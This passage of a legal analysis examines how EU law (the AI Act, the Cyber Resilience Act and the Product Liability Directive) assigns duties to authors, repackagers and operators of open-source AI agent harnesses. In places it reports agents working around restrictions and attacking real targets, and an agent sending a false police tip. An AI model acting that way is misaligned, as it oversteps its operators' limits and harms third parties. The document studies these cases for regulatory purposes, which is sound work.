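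The author who wrote "any task" might need only a clear list of excluded uses, repeated in the README, the documentation and the website, to keep the harness out of the tier, even though the list would not make the software safer. A company that used the harness to rank applicants anyway would be the one changing its purpose.

An open-source project has a harder time describing its intended purpose consistently than a company with a marketing department, because volunteers write tutorials and outsiders publish add-ons. If someone uploads a CV-ranking skill to the project's official marketplace, the skill could look like one of the examples that undermine a disclaimer. The draft's general principles do not address material that outsiders contribute.

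"Authorised testing only" keeps a harness out of the high-risk tier for a different reason. Penetration testing isn't an Annex III use, so the author has no high-risk use to disclaim. The extortionist's use is foreseeable misuse, and the company's ranking of applicants would be a use the author ruled out. The author's sincerity doesn't affect whether the harness is high-risk, because even proof that Cyberspike meant Villager for criminals would not show an Annex III purpose.

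The disclaimer in the last README fails because the video shows the agent ranking candidates, which goes beyond organising their documents. If the ranking involves evaluating candidates' personal characteristics, it is probably also profiling, which would rule out the exceptions in Article 6(3). If the video instead showed the agent copying dates and job titles into a spreadsheet, the author would have a decent case that the task was only procedural.

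Someone could fork the penetration-testing version, paste in the "any task" text and publish identical code in a different legal class. The text does have some bearing on risk, because a recruitment demo, for example, will attract recruiters. But it is only loosely connected to what the code can do, and an author who wants to avoid duties can change it in minutes.

### Attack tools outside the high-risk tier

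The Act has a second gap, which better-written READMEs cannot close. Annex III does not cover breaking into computers, so a harness openly built to find and exploit security weaknesses can escape the high-risk tier, while a household assistant described as "for any task" may fall into it because someone could use it for hiring.

Some entries in the annex come close to covering attack harnesses. The law-enforcement area has five uses, which Freshfields lists as assessing the risk to victims, polygraph-type tools, evaluating evidence, assessing the risk of offending, and profiling. A police force that hacks a suspect's phone is doing none of these. The critical-infrastructure entry covers AI that serves as a safety component, which can qualify because its failure would endanger people. A harness used to attack a power grid or water system does its damage when it works properly. One of the Act's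 recitals also excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity.

Recital 110 of the Act lists offensive cyber capabilities among the systemic risks that the most capable general-purpose models may pose. The resulting duties fall on the company that provides the model, not on the harness author.

This may have been a reasonable choice. Unauthorised access is already a crime, and many of the high-risk duties, such as checking training data for bias, were designed for decisions about people and would do little to stop a break-in. Still, an author who publishes an attack harness with no logging or approval steps breaches no high-risk duty under the Act. Even a README that offered the harness for unauthorised break-ins would not make it high-risk, although the author might face prosecution under criminal laws on tools "designed primarily" for hacking.

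Adding a general entry on offensive hacking to the annex would probably require amending the Act. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, but Article 7 limits these additions to the eight existing areas.

The new entry would also share the weakness of the purpose test. If it covered systems "intended" for attacking computers, it would apply to penetration-testing harnesses whose authors describe them honestly, but a less scrupulous author could avoid it by publishing much the same harness as a coding agent. That description might even be true, since ordinary coding harnesses can already do much of this work.

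### A ban that looks beyond purpose

Article 5 lists the practices the Act bans. The European Commission counts nine, and hacking is not one of them. But the newest ban, which legislators added in 2026, departs from the purpose test in a way that matters for harnesses.

The AI Act ban covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It starts applying on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

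Under the European Union's amending regulation, a provider may not release a system whose intended purpose is to generate such material. That much is a familiar purpose test. A provider also may not release a system meant for something else if two conditions are met:

- The system's design, capabilities or features make the material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without significant technical modification.
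- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that outcome reliably, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

So the ban depends on missing safeguards as well as purpose, and foreseeable misuse helps determine whether a provider may release the system. For users, only purpose matters, so someone who uses a poorly protected image generator to make landscapes does not violate the ban, and neither does someone who produces forbidden material by accident.

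A recital lists refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The recital also states that what a provider can do about reported misuse depends on how it released the system, and mentions open-source releases.

AlgorithmWatch (2026), a non-profit that studies automated systems, raised this problem in April, while the ban was still under discussion. It argued that providers with appropriate safeguards should not be liable when third parties misuse or jailbreak their systems, and suggested further protection for open-source providers who take reasonable precautions. Legislators limited the requirement to measures that are reasonable for the particular system, but did not exempt open-source releases.

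A similar rule for attack harnesses would fit the problem better than a purpose test in one respect, because the author could not avoid it by rewriting the README. The recital expects providers of systems meant to generate intimate images to distribute them in a way that allows reliable collection and proof of the depicted person's consent. A penetration-testing harness could likewise require proof of the network owner's authorisation before it scans anything.

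The parallel fails in practice for two reasons. First, a filter can often recognise a nude image, but a network scan looks the same whether or not the network's owner has agreed to it. Second, the new ban depends on what users can do without "significant technical modification", a phrase that the article does not define. In an open harness, removing the authorisation check might mean deleting one line. If that is not a significant modification, hardly any safeguard in open code would be adequate. If it is, the author could satisfy the rule with a check that anyone able to edit a text file could remove.

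### Starting from what the agent does

The inventory that Nannini and colleagues recommend is a more practical starting point than the product description. It covers the agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and the people affected, and the provider works out which laws each entry triggers.

The taxonomy of nine kinds of agent shows how intended purpose would determine risk. A customer-service agent that looks up orders and issues refunds mainly triggers transparency and data-protection duties, but it falls under Annex III if a company builds it into credit or insurance decisions. An accounting agent that matches invoices to purchase orders mostly raises data-protection issues until it starts assessing people's creditworthiness. A recruitment agent that screens and ranks candidates is high-risk from the start. In each case, the provider assesses the agent's particular actions rather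 than its label as an "assistant".

Intended purpose remains the legal test, and the inventory helps a provider discover when a product's behaviour doesn't match its stated purpose. A provider using it would immediately notice the mismatch in the case of the README with the recruitment video.

For a free harness, the author can list the tools but not all the actions they allow. An email tool's actions are easy to list, because it only reads, drafts and sends. But a shell tool can run any program on the operator's computer, so an accurate entry for it would be "anything". The operator can more easily complete the inventory, at least for a fixed task such as ranking applicants. The method also cannot fill the hacking gap, because an action such as taking over an administrator's account on a hospital server falls under criminal law and probably data-protection law, but under nothing in Annex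 III.

Osmond and Jego (2026) raise a deeper objection in *Mind the Gap*. They call the Act's reliance on a static intended purpose and on foreseeable misuse its "foundational flaw". Because an agent works out its steps as it runs and its developer did not program them, they consider all the intermediate actions inherently unforeseeable to the developer. This objection would apply to an inventory as much as to a statement of purpose.

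A developer can predict that an agent with a shell and open internet access may sometimes run a command it shouldn't, even if they can't predict which command it will run at a given step. After the incidents of 2026, in which agents worked around restrictions and attacked real targets outside a test, harness developers can't call such behaviour unforeseeable.

Osmond and Jego come close to conceding this when they discuss the UK data-protection regulator's worry that an agent's purposes could be too wide. They reply that the system prompt and the tools a developer grants strictly limit what an agent can do, and that if an agent reaches data it doesn't need, the developer failed to control its access. If so, the developer can foresee the range of possible actions, though not the particular steps.

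The objection exposes a problem in the wording of Article 3(13), which concerns the *use* of a system in an unintended way. When Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police site, nobody had set out to use it for that. The operator's purpose was legitimate, but the agent chose an improper means. One could stretch "interaction with other systems" to cover this, but the definition fits human misuse much better than a tool that goes wrong during proper use.

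The requirements for high-risk systems can deal with some of this, because they include robustness, human oversight and cybersecurity. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet them if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. They also stress that ordinary code outside the generative model should keep an agent's privileges to a minimum, so that the limits hold whatever the model outputs.

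Both papers therefore come close to judging risk by the harness's permission settings, though they start from opposite positions. The permissions that determine what an agent may read, send, run or delete describe its risk more accurately than a statement of its purpose. But when a harness is open-source, the harness's author sets the default permissions and the operator can change all of them, so a test based on permissions would have to apply to both author and operator.

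## Who is the provider and who is the deployer

The AI Act has no separate role for a person who writes code. It divides most of its duties between providers and deployers, so the author of a harness and the company that runs it have duties only if they meet one of those definitions. *Article 3* defines a provider as a person or organization that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system "under its authority", unless the use is personal and non-professional. In the European Commission's example, the developer of a CV-screening tool is a provider, and a bank that uses it is a deployer.

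The word "authority" matters because several people may help run one agent. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret it as responsibility for deciding to deploy a system and for how it is used. So when an employee follows the employer's procedures, the deployer is the employer, not the employee. An organisation also remains the deployer when contractors run the system on its behalf and under its control. In the hospital example, the penetration tester normally picks the harness and decides how to use it, so the tester or his firm would be the deployer rather than the hospital. The guidelines are about the Act's bans and aren't binding, but the definitions they interpret apply throughout the Act.

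Other roles include importer and distributor. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) maps six roles and how an actor can move between them. An actor can also hold more than one role at once. For example, anyone who builds a system and then uses it is both its provider and its deployer.

### When free code reaches the market

The definition of a provider depends on terms that come from EU product law, as the Austrian regulator RTR points out. "Making available on the market" means supplying a system for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. "Placing on the market" is the first such supply. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for its first use, directly to a deployer or for the supplier's own use.

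A harness's author can be its provider even if the harness is free. The definitions apply "whether in return for payment or free of charge", and the Commission counts direct downloads as a means of supply, along with cloud services and programming interfaces. The author must be acting commercially, but that does not require charging for the harness. A company that gives one away to sell access to its model is plainly acting commercially.

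Volunteers are harder to classify. The Commission refers readers to the Blue Guide, its handbook on product rules, for the meaning of these terms. The test there is whether someone supplies a product in a business-related context, taking into account how regularly they supply it and what they intend. In principle, this excludes occasional supplies by hobbyists. A student who uploads a weekend project is probably not placing anything on the market, while a maintainer who publishes a release every week and sells support contracts probably is. Many popular projects are somewhere in between.

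The definition of putting into service doesn't mention commercial activity. An authority could therefore argue that a volunteer supplies the harness "for first use directly to the deployer" each time a company downloads it. The text doesn't rule this argument out, but it seems weak. "Directly" suggests a handover to a particular user, and someone who posts files in a public repository doesn't know who will download them.

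### A system, a component or neither

A deployer always uses an AI system, while a provider supplies an AI system or a general-purpose AI model. A harness is not a model, and without a model it may not be an AI system either. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists seven elements in the definition of an AI system: a machine basis, autonomy, adaptiveness, objectives, inference, outputs and interaction. A bare harness has a machine basis, is designed for autonomy, and can interact with its surroundings through its tools, but the model does the inference.

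The European Commission counts both machine learning and logic-based methods as inference, and the latter include deductive engines and some kinds of search. A harness with its own rule-based planner might therefore qualify even without a language model, though most current harnesses leave the planning to the model.

Recital 97 of the Act and the European Commission's answer on agents both describe a model that becomes a system once someone adds parts such as an interface. Neither deals with parts that don't yet have a model, but these are presumably only components, as a model is when it has no interface. Article 25(4) also gives such parts a place in the Act by mentioning suppliers of "tools, services, components, or processes" separately from suppliers of AI systems (the next section covers its open-source exception).

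One could instead view a harness sold without a model as an AI system, since it has no use except with a model. A drone sold without its battery is still a drone. But a battery only powers the drone, whereas a model supplies the ability that makes something an AI system. The component reading looks stronger for a harness that doesn't specify a model.

The author's case for not being the provider looks weaker when the author presets a commercial model. The author has then picked the model, written instructions for it and probably tested the combination, and the user only has to paste in an account key. The author begins to resemble what the Act calls a downstream provider, which is a provider of an AI system that integrates an AI model. That model may come from another company "based on contractual relations", and the author could argue that the contract with the AI company is usually the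 user's. That isn't a very good defence, because the author made nearly all the design choices and the user only paid for the model.

If the author bundles a downloadable model with the harness, the package is a complete AI system. A harness with no model selected and one with a preset model might differ by a single line in a settings file, but perhaps only the second has a provider when its author releases it.

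### One harness in five pairs of hands

Suppose a volunteer in Portugal publishes a harness with no default model. A German firm adds a model and an installer, and sells the result under a new name as an office assistant. Its documentation clearly excludes use in hiring. A cloud host offers the product to its customers. One customer, a company, uses it to rank job applicants, and a recruiter there types in the requests.

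| Who | Likely role | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer author | Supplier of a component, not a provider | Presetting a model and acting commercially |
| Repackager | Provider | Little, since it completes the system and sells it |
| Cloud host | Distributor | Selling a version it has developed under its own name |
| Company | Deployer, and also provider once it ranks applicants | Keeping to ordinary office tasks |
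| Recruiter | None | Installing the agent without the company's approval |

The cloud host's role depends on what it offers. A host that only rents out servers, on which customers install whatever they like, probably has no role. One that supplies the repackager's product under the repackager's name fits the definition of a distributor, which is anyone in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, who makes a system available. If the host adds its own model and tools and puts its own brand on the result, it is the provider of its own system.

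The recruiter is neither provider nor deployer as long as she works within the company's procedures. If she installs the agent on her own without telling anyone, the company can argue that it never decided to deploy it. She is using the agent professionally, so the exclusion for personal use doesn't apply, and on a literal reading she might be the deployer. An authority would probably still treat the company as the deployer, particularly if managers had relied on the rankings.

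### A company that assembles its own agent

The company could also skip the repackager and the host. It would download the volunteer's bare harness, connect it to a commercial model with an account key, and give it access to the folder of applications.

This probably makes the company a provider as well as a deployer. "Putting into service" includes supply "for own use", and the Commission's examples include a public authority that develops a fraud-scoring system in-house and uses it. If the bare harness was only a component, no AI system existed until the company joined the parts. The company also wrote the instructions, chose the tools and set the purpose, so nobody has a better claim to be the system's developer.

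This reasoning has two weak points. The Act does not define "develops", and spending an afternoon filling in settings may not seem like development. A provider must also put the system into service under its own name or trademark, and an internal tool may not have a name. But the Commission's in-house example has no public brand either, and if the company isn't the provider, a system that ranks people for jobs has no provider, which an authority would be unlikely to accept.

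From December 2027, a small firm in this position would have to assess the agent against the high-risk requirements before using it, even if it has no one who can read the harness's code. If it had bought a recruitment product from a vendor that had already done the assessment, it would have only a deployer's duties.

### How Article 25 moves the provider role

Where somebody has already supplied a finished system, Article 25(1) can turn another actor into its provider. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 25*, covers three circumstances:

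- Under point (a), someone puts their name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
- Under point (b), someone makes a substantial modification to such a system and it remains high-risk.
- Under point (c), someone changes the intended purpose of a system that "has not been classified as high-risk", so that it becomes high-risk.

Point (a) would apply to a firm that forks a high-risk harness and sells it under a new brand. It does not apply to rebranding a system that is not high-risk. A contract between the firm and the original provider can allocate the duties differently, but common open-source licences such as MIT do not mention these duties.

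Point (b) depends on the conformity assessment, in which a provider shows that a high-risk system meets the requirements. A modification is substantial if that assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants to entry-level jobs. The retailer then feeds it attendance records and performance reviews so that it can also assess existing staff for promotion, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. That is likely to be a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if the retailer only lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, or if the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one.

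Schnurr includes agent scaffolding, meaning harness code, among the changes that can alter a system's risk. A company could therefore become a provider by wrapping an approved recruitment tool in a free harness that lets it search the web and email candidates. But point (b) is hard to apply to changes to the harness itself. Users swap models and tools all the time, and a free harness has usually never had a conformity assessment that the changed version could be compared with.

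Point (c) is therefore the most relevant to general harnesses. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company licenses a general chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it, using a prepared prompt that returns a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it changed the chat system's purpose, even if it made no technical changes. Schnurr is less sure about a company that gives all its staff a general assistant, which HR employees then use to summarise CVs and sometimes to compare candidates. A low threshold for what counts as a change of purpose would turn many deployers into providers.

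The company in the chain above is clearly a provider, because it asked for a ranking and the repackager's documentation had excluded hiring. A clear exclusion like this moves the provider role from the repackager to the customer. If the repackager had advertised an agent "for any task", the Commission's draft guidelines would already treat the product as high-risk. Using it for hiring would then not have made it high-risk, and the company would be only a deployer.

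This gives customers a weak reason to prefer vaguely described products. A seller who didn't realise that its office assistant was high-risk will not have assessed it, so the customer would be relying on a product that breaks the rules.

### What the first provider still owes

When another party becomes the provider of a system, Article 25(2) releases the first provider from that role for that specific system but requires it to cooperate closely with the new provider. The 2026 amendment specified that, where relevant, this cooperation includes handing over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, explaining known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted technical access for purposes such as testing.

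Publishing a harness's code already gives others some of the information they need to assess it. Anyone can test the harness, and the project's public bug list may describe its failures better than a formal document would. But volunteers rarely write the kind of documentation that a conformity assessment requires, and a company that had to write it would need their help because the code alone would not be enough.

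The first provider does not have to cooperate if it "has clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Schnurr treats this exception as a release from the duties of cooperation and documentation, and so do Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) in *Regulating AI Agents*. The rest of the exception mentions only those duties. Read literally, the exception would cancel the whole of Article 25(2), including the sentence that releases the first provider from its role. An author who forbade high-risk use would then remain a provider because a company had ignored him, which can't be the intention.

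If the author of a harness counts as a provider, one sentence in the README restricting its use could therefore help keep the harness out of the high-risk tier. If a company then used the harness for hiring, that sentence could also make the company the provider and excuse the author from helping it. Schnurr points out that nobody has settled where such a restriction must appear, or whether the first provider must back it up with technical safeguards. Requiring safeguards would make sense for a hosted product, whose provider can block some uses, but a company could remove them from open code.

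The Act also doesn't appear to require the new provider to tell the first one what it has done. An author may not learn that a company has turned the harness into a hiring system until the company asks for documents.

### People who fit the roles badly

A hobbyist who connects a harness to her own calendar is not a deployer. But the Commission treats any activity that regularly brings a person economic benefit as professional. So if she is a freelance translator and lets the same agent answer clients, she becomes a deployer for that part of its work, even though the inbox and settings are the same.

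The exclusion also covers only the obligations of deployers. By joining a harness to a model at home, she arguably puts a system into service for her own use, as the company did, which would make her a provider too. This could matter if her agent writes to strangers. William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published*, a law firm's commentary, reports that under the Commission's final transparency guidelines, agents must disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act. The provider must design the agent to do this. An authority seems very unlikely to pursue a private person over this, and the German regulator's view is that the Act does not cover private use. The requirement that a provider act "under its own name or trademark" also makes little sense inside a household. But the Act would be clearer if the exclusion covered people who assemble an agent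 for themselves.

An anonymous author can be a provider in principle. A pseudonym or project name ought to count as the author's "own name", since otherwise anyone could avoid being a provider by staying anonymous. In practice, an authority cannot fine someone it cannot identify. It could try to have the code withdrawn, which under the Act means preventing further supply, but that would not affect copies already on other people's computers.

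Most contributors to a project with hundreds of them are not providers. Someone who sends in a bug fix has developed a small part of the code but hasn't placed anything on the market. The best candidate for provider is whoever publishes the releases under the project's name, such as a company or a foundation. If a few volunteers publish them together without forming an organisation, they might jointly be an "other body", a phrase in the definition that the Act does not explain. Each volunteer would want to know whether an authority could hold them individually responsible for a release that another approved.

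The Act covers providers anywhere in the world if they place a system on the EU market or put it into service there, or if people use its output in the EU. A public repository is open to European users by default, so an American volunteer who meets the other conditions for being a provider could come within the Act without having considered Europe at all. The Act would be harder to enforce against that volunteer. It allows for an authorised representative, someone in the EU who accepts a written mandate to carry out the provider's duties, but an unpaid author is unlikely to appoint one. An authority would find it easier to act against a European business, such as an importer, which is an EU firm that places the American's system on the market under the American's name.

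The extortionist is a deployer. The Commission holds that crime is never a purely personal activity, even when the criminal seeks no economic benefit, so the label would also fit the activist who attacked European political parties. The label makes little difference to either of them, and the hobbyist, who means no harm, has more reason to worry about these definitions. Most deployer duties apply only to high-risk systems, and breaking into computers is not a high-risk use. Even if it were, someone already risking prison for extortion would not follow the instructions for use.

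### Do the roles collapse for agents?

Osmond and Jego argue that the separation between provider and deployer "collapses" when people assemble agents from parts. In their example, a deployer takes an openly available model, wraps it in a loop built with the open-source toolkit LangChain, and connects it to a live database. They think this fundamentally changes what the system can do, and that the Act offers no clear framework for deciding who is liable for the result.

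This example is one of the easier ones to classify. The model's developer is the provider of a general-purpose model. The person who built the loop and connected the database has developed an AI system and put it into service, and is both its provider and its deployer. The two roles remain distinct when one person holds both, and the Commission's guidelines expressly allow for this. If the person had started with a finished system and turned it to a high-risk use, point (c) would have transferred the provider role to them.

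Gardhouse and colleagues consider Article 25(2) a partial answer to a related problem. A model's developer cannot anticipate every risk that arises when someone combines the model with particular tools in a particular setting, so risk management has to continue downstream. The duty to cooperate gives the new provider some of the information it needs to do so.

"Partial" seems right because Article 25 moves the provider role only when the result is a high-risk system. Someone who gives a finished coding agent administrator access and switches off its approval steps makes it far more dangerous without triggering Article 25. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that shifting responsibility to users can undermine risk management when they lack practical control. A small company may become the provider of a harness it cannot repair and have no right to help from the people who could.

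Agents can also take on a high-risk purpose that nobody chose. Suppose a company tells its general assistant to clear a backlog of emails, some of which are job applications, and the agent, without being told to, ranks the candidates and answers only the best ones. Point (c) applies only if someone modified the intended purpose, which nobody did here. Schnurr concludes that the provision is badly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. One could hold the company responsible for giving the agent access to the inbox, but Article 25 is about the system's purpose.

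Responsibility is harder still to assign when several agents interact. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren cites an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% when each worked separately. Both models are old now, but the experiment shows how risk can come from combining models. If one company joins the models in its harness, the law can treat that company as the provider of the whole system. If agents belonging to different companies interact online through a shared protocol, nobody has assembled the system, and each company sees only its own side of the exchange.

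The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that will explain in more detail when each of the article's three circumstances may apply. It had not published them by early December 2026, a year before the duties for Annex III uses begin. Schnurr wants the guidelines to cover agents whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. It would be equally useful to include an example of a company that downloads a free harness with no model and connects one itself.

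## What releasing the code free of charge exempts

An author who gives a harness away may be exempt from duties that a company selling the same code would have. Three EU laws contain such exemptions. The AI Act regulates AI systems, the Cyber Resilience Act regulates the security of software and connected devices, and the Product Liability Directive entitles people to compensation when a defective product harms them. The laws distinguish free from commercial software in slightly different ways, so an author can be exempt from one and still have duties under another.

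### What the AI Act leaves out

Article 2(12) exempts open-source AI systems from the AI Act unless they are high-risk, banned by Article 5 or subject to transparency duties under Article 50. Osborne (2025), in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, a guide from Linux Foundation Europe, points out that this leaves only systems with minimal or no risk, which have no obligations anyway. This is nearly right, except that their providers have a mild duty to support staff in learning about AI. A volunteer with no staff gains nothing from being exempt from that duty.

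Article 25(4) is more useful to harness authors. Anyone who supplies a tool or component for a high-risk system must normally have a written agreement with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help they will give. Suppliers who release their work under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. *Recital 89*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, only encourages these authors to publish standard documentation.

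If a company downloads a volunteer's bare harness and builds a system for ranking job applicants, the company has to assess the system and the volunteer doesn't have to help. But if the volunteer preset a model, even with one line in a settings file, he arguably supplied a finished system, and the duty to cooperate in Article 25(2) has no open-source exception of its own. Article 2(12), which takes some open-source systems out of the Act altogether, doesn't cover his harness once the company has put it into service as a high-risk system. He might therefore lose the best protection the Act gives open-source authors, unless his README clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

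### Which payments end the exemption

The European Commission's *Recital 103* denies the open-source exceptions to AI components supplied for a price or "otherwise monetised". Article 2(12) doesn't mention money, and recitals aren't binding, but courts use them to interpret the law. Monetising a component includes charging for technical support or other related services, and using personal data for anything except improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A harness could therefore collect crash reports to fix security flaws, but its author would lose the exemption by selling users' browsing histories to advertisers.

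Putting code in an open repository is not monetisation in itself. Transactions between microenterprises (broadly, businesses with fewer than ten staff) don't end the exemption either. The recital doesn't mention donations or sponsorship. A tip from a user hardly seems like monetisation, but "otherwise monetised" might cover a donation that buys early access to new versions.

This test overlaps with the definition of a provider. An author places a system on the market only by acting commercially, and most commercial activity also ends the exemption. Article 2(12) therefore matters mainly to anyone who publishes code in a business setting without earning anything from it, such as a company that releases an internal tool.

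### Harnesses that write to people

Article 50 removes much of what is left of the exemption. Its first duty applies to AI systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 50 AI Act*). The provider must design such a system so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed person. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* lists AI agents, chatbots and avatars as examples of these systems.

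A coding harness that works in its operator's own folders probably raises no problem, since the operator knows what is running. But a harness that answers the operator's email writes to people who never installed it and may believe that a person is replying. If the author designed the harness to do this, it falls under Article 50, and the open-source exemption doesn't apply, no matter how little the author earns.

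A second duty, which could cover far more harnesses, requires providers of systems that generate content to mark the output so that software can detect it as AI-generated. *Zooming in on AI*, a commentary by the law firm A&O Shearman, lists systems that generate synthetic text among those outside the exemption. Nearly every harness connected to a language model generates text, so on a literal reading few would stay exempt.

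The duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, systems on the market by then had until 2 December to add the technical marking. The firm also says fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with lower limits for small businesses.

Only the provider of an AI system has these design duties, so an author who publishes a bare harness may escape them. For authors who do have these duties, marking output is a technical task. The simplest way to meet the duty to inform people would be a default line in every outgoing message stating that an AI wrote it and for whom. An operator could delete the line, but the duty concerns how the provider designs the system, so the deletion probably wouldn't put the author in breach.

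### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers software that connects to a device or network, whether or not it involves AI. A bare harness may fall outside the AI Act because it is only a component, but it is clearly the kind of software that the Cyber Resilience Act covers. Whether that law applies to the harness depends on whether someone supplies it commercially.

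The Act aims to make products secure against attack. It would deal with a flaw in a harness that lets criminals into a hobbyist's computer, but not with an extortionist who uses a well-built harness to attack a hospital. A company could sell a penetration-testing tool that meets every requirement even if the tool is popular with criminals.

Its recitals are more favourable to free software than those of the AI Act. Free and open-source software is not commercial if its maker does not monetise it, even if it has regular releases or outside funding. Signs of commercial supply include charging a price, earning money from other services through the software, and requiring personal data for purposes unrelated to security, compatibility or interoperability.

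The European Commission's guidance on these tests, published on 27 July 2026, isn't binding, but national authorities will probably follow it. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that a donation link does not show an intention to make a profit, even if donations exceed the project's costs. Donations count as a price only when they function as one. The Commission's March draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), gives the example of a developer who provides security updates only to donors.

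The two Acts differ on paid support. Under the draft Cyber Resilience Act guidance, an author can sell optional training or consultancy alongside a free download without making the download commercial. An individual who bundles support with the software can also charge enough to cover reasonable living expenses. Under recital 103 of the AI Act, paid technical support ends the exemption, with no allowance for recovering costs. The same support contract could therefore end an author's exemption under the AI Act but not under the Cyber Resilience Act.

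The guidance is also clearer than the AI Act about projects with many contributors. The people responsible for free software are those who publish it and have primary control over its development and releases. Someone who only contributes code has no duties, even if they have technical permission to change the repository.

### Reporting now, security requirements from December 2027

Whoever supplies software commercially under their own name is its manufacturer. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw in their product that they learn attackers are exploiting, and any severe incident that affects the product's security. This includes products already on the market. *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), an independent guide from cyberresilienceact.eu, sets out the timetable for exploited flaws. The manufacturer must send a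 first warning within 24 hours, more detail within 72 hours, and a final report within two weeks of a fix. Reports go through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

The manufacturer of a commercial harness would have to report a flaw in it that criminals used to steal its users' passwords. But it would normally have nothing to report if criminals used the harness to break into a hospital, because the exploited flaw would be in the hospital's systems.

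The rest of the manufacturer's duties begin on 11 December 2027. BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software* lists secure design, technical documentation and a conformity assessment before release. Orrick adds that manufacturers must generally handle security flaws for at least five years, unless the product will be in use for less time. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

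A fast-changing harness might need several assessments. In the Commission's draft, giving a dashboard the power to control the machines it monitors counts as a substantial modification and requires a new assessment, unless the manufacturer's original assessment covered the change. The same would probably apply to an email assistant that could only read messages and later gains access to a shell.

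### Is the backer a steward or a manufacturer?

Lawmakers created a category with lighter obligations, the open-source software steward, for organisations that look after free software without selling it. A steward is a legal person, such as a company or foundation, that gives sustained support to free software meant for commercial use and keeps the project viable. According to GitHub's *What the EU's new software legislation means for developers* (2024), the category followed conversations with the open-source community.

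A steward has to write a cybersecurity policy that covers how the project handles flaws, and cooperate with the authorities. Its reporting duties depend on what it does for the project. Under the draft guidance, a foundation that manages only the brand and events has no duty to report. One that runs the project's servers has to report severe incidents on them, and one that supplies engineers also has to report exploited flaws. It isn't entirely clear when stewards must start reporting. The article on manufacturers' reports began to apply in September 2026, but the article that extends those reports to stewards doesn't apply until December 2027. The European Commission states that stewards face no administrative fines, although an authority can require them to correct a breach.

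When a foundation or company backs a harness, whether it counts as a steward or a manufacturer depends on who controls the releases and who earns money through the software. A sponsor that only gives money is neither. A non-profit foundation that publishes and maintains the harness is normally its steward. It can still be a steward if it earns money from the software, as long as everything left after costs goes to non-profit aims. The draft's example is a browser that earns money from search-engine partnerships.

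A company that publishes and monetises the harness is a manufacturer. One that publishes the code without monetising it, but uses the same code in its own paid products, is a steward, as with the free JavaScript library in another of the draft's examples.

AI companies are harder to classify when they publish a free harness that works best with their own paid model. The draft guidance describes a free VPN app, which routes a user's internet traffic through remote servers and lets users pay for extra ones. Its publisher counts as a manufacturer because the app is used to sell another service. A harness preset to its publisher's paid model looks very similar. The company could reply that the harness also works with competitors' models, which makes it more like the library. This would be more convincing if the harness did not default to the company's own service.

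Some supporters may become stewards without expecting to. The Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026) criticises the final text for not exempting organisations that give only incidental support. The definition requires sustained support, so a company that fixes one bug should not count as a steward, but one that lends the project an engineer every month might. The *Stewards Playbook* from OpenSSF, an industry group on open-source security, warns that a steward that starts to monetise a project becomes its manufacturer from then on, though not for earlier versions.

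### The Product Liability Directive

The new Product Liability Directive replaces a 1985 law. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for countries to write it into national law, and the directive covers products that reach the market after that date. Someone harmed by a defective product has to show the defect, the damage and a link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

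Recital 13 of the EU Product Liability Directive, reproduced in the legal database Lexaris, treats software as a product whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024), a chart from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial.

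Suppose the hobbyist's agent wrongly deletes her family photos. The directive covers the loss of data that people don't use professionally, as the online guide Cyber Laws explains. If she downloaded the harness from a volunteer who earns nothing from it, she has no claim against him under the directive. If a company had built the same harness into a paid assistant, she could claim against the company, even if the fault lay in the volunteer's code. The company could not avoid liability by copying the MIT licence's disclaimer, because the directive does not let a company exclude its liability to an injured person by contract.

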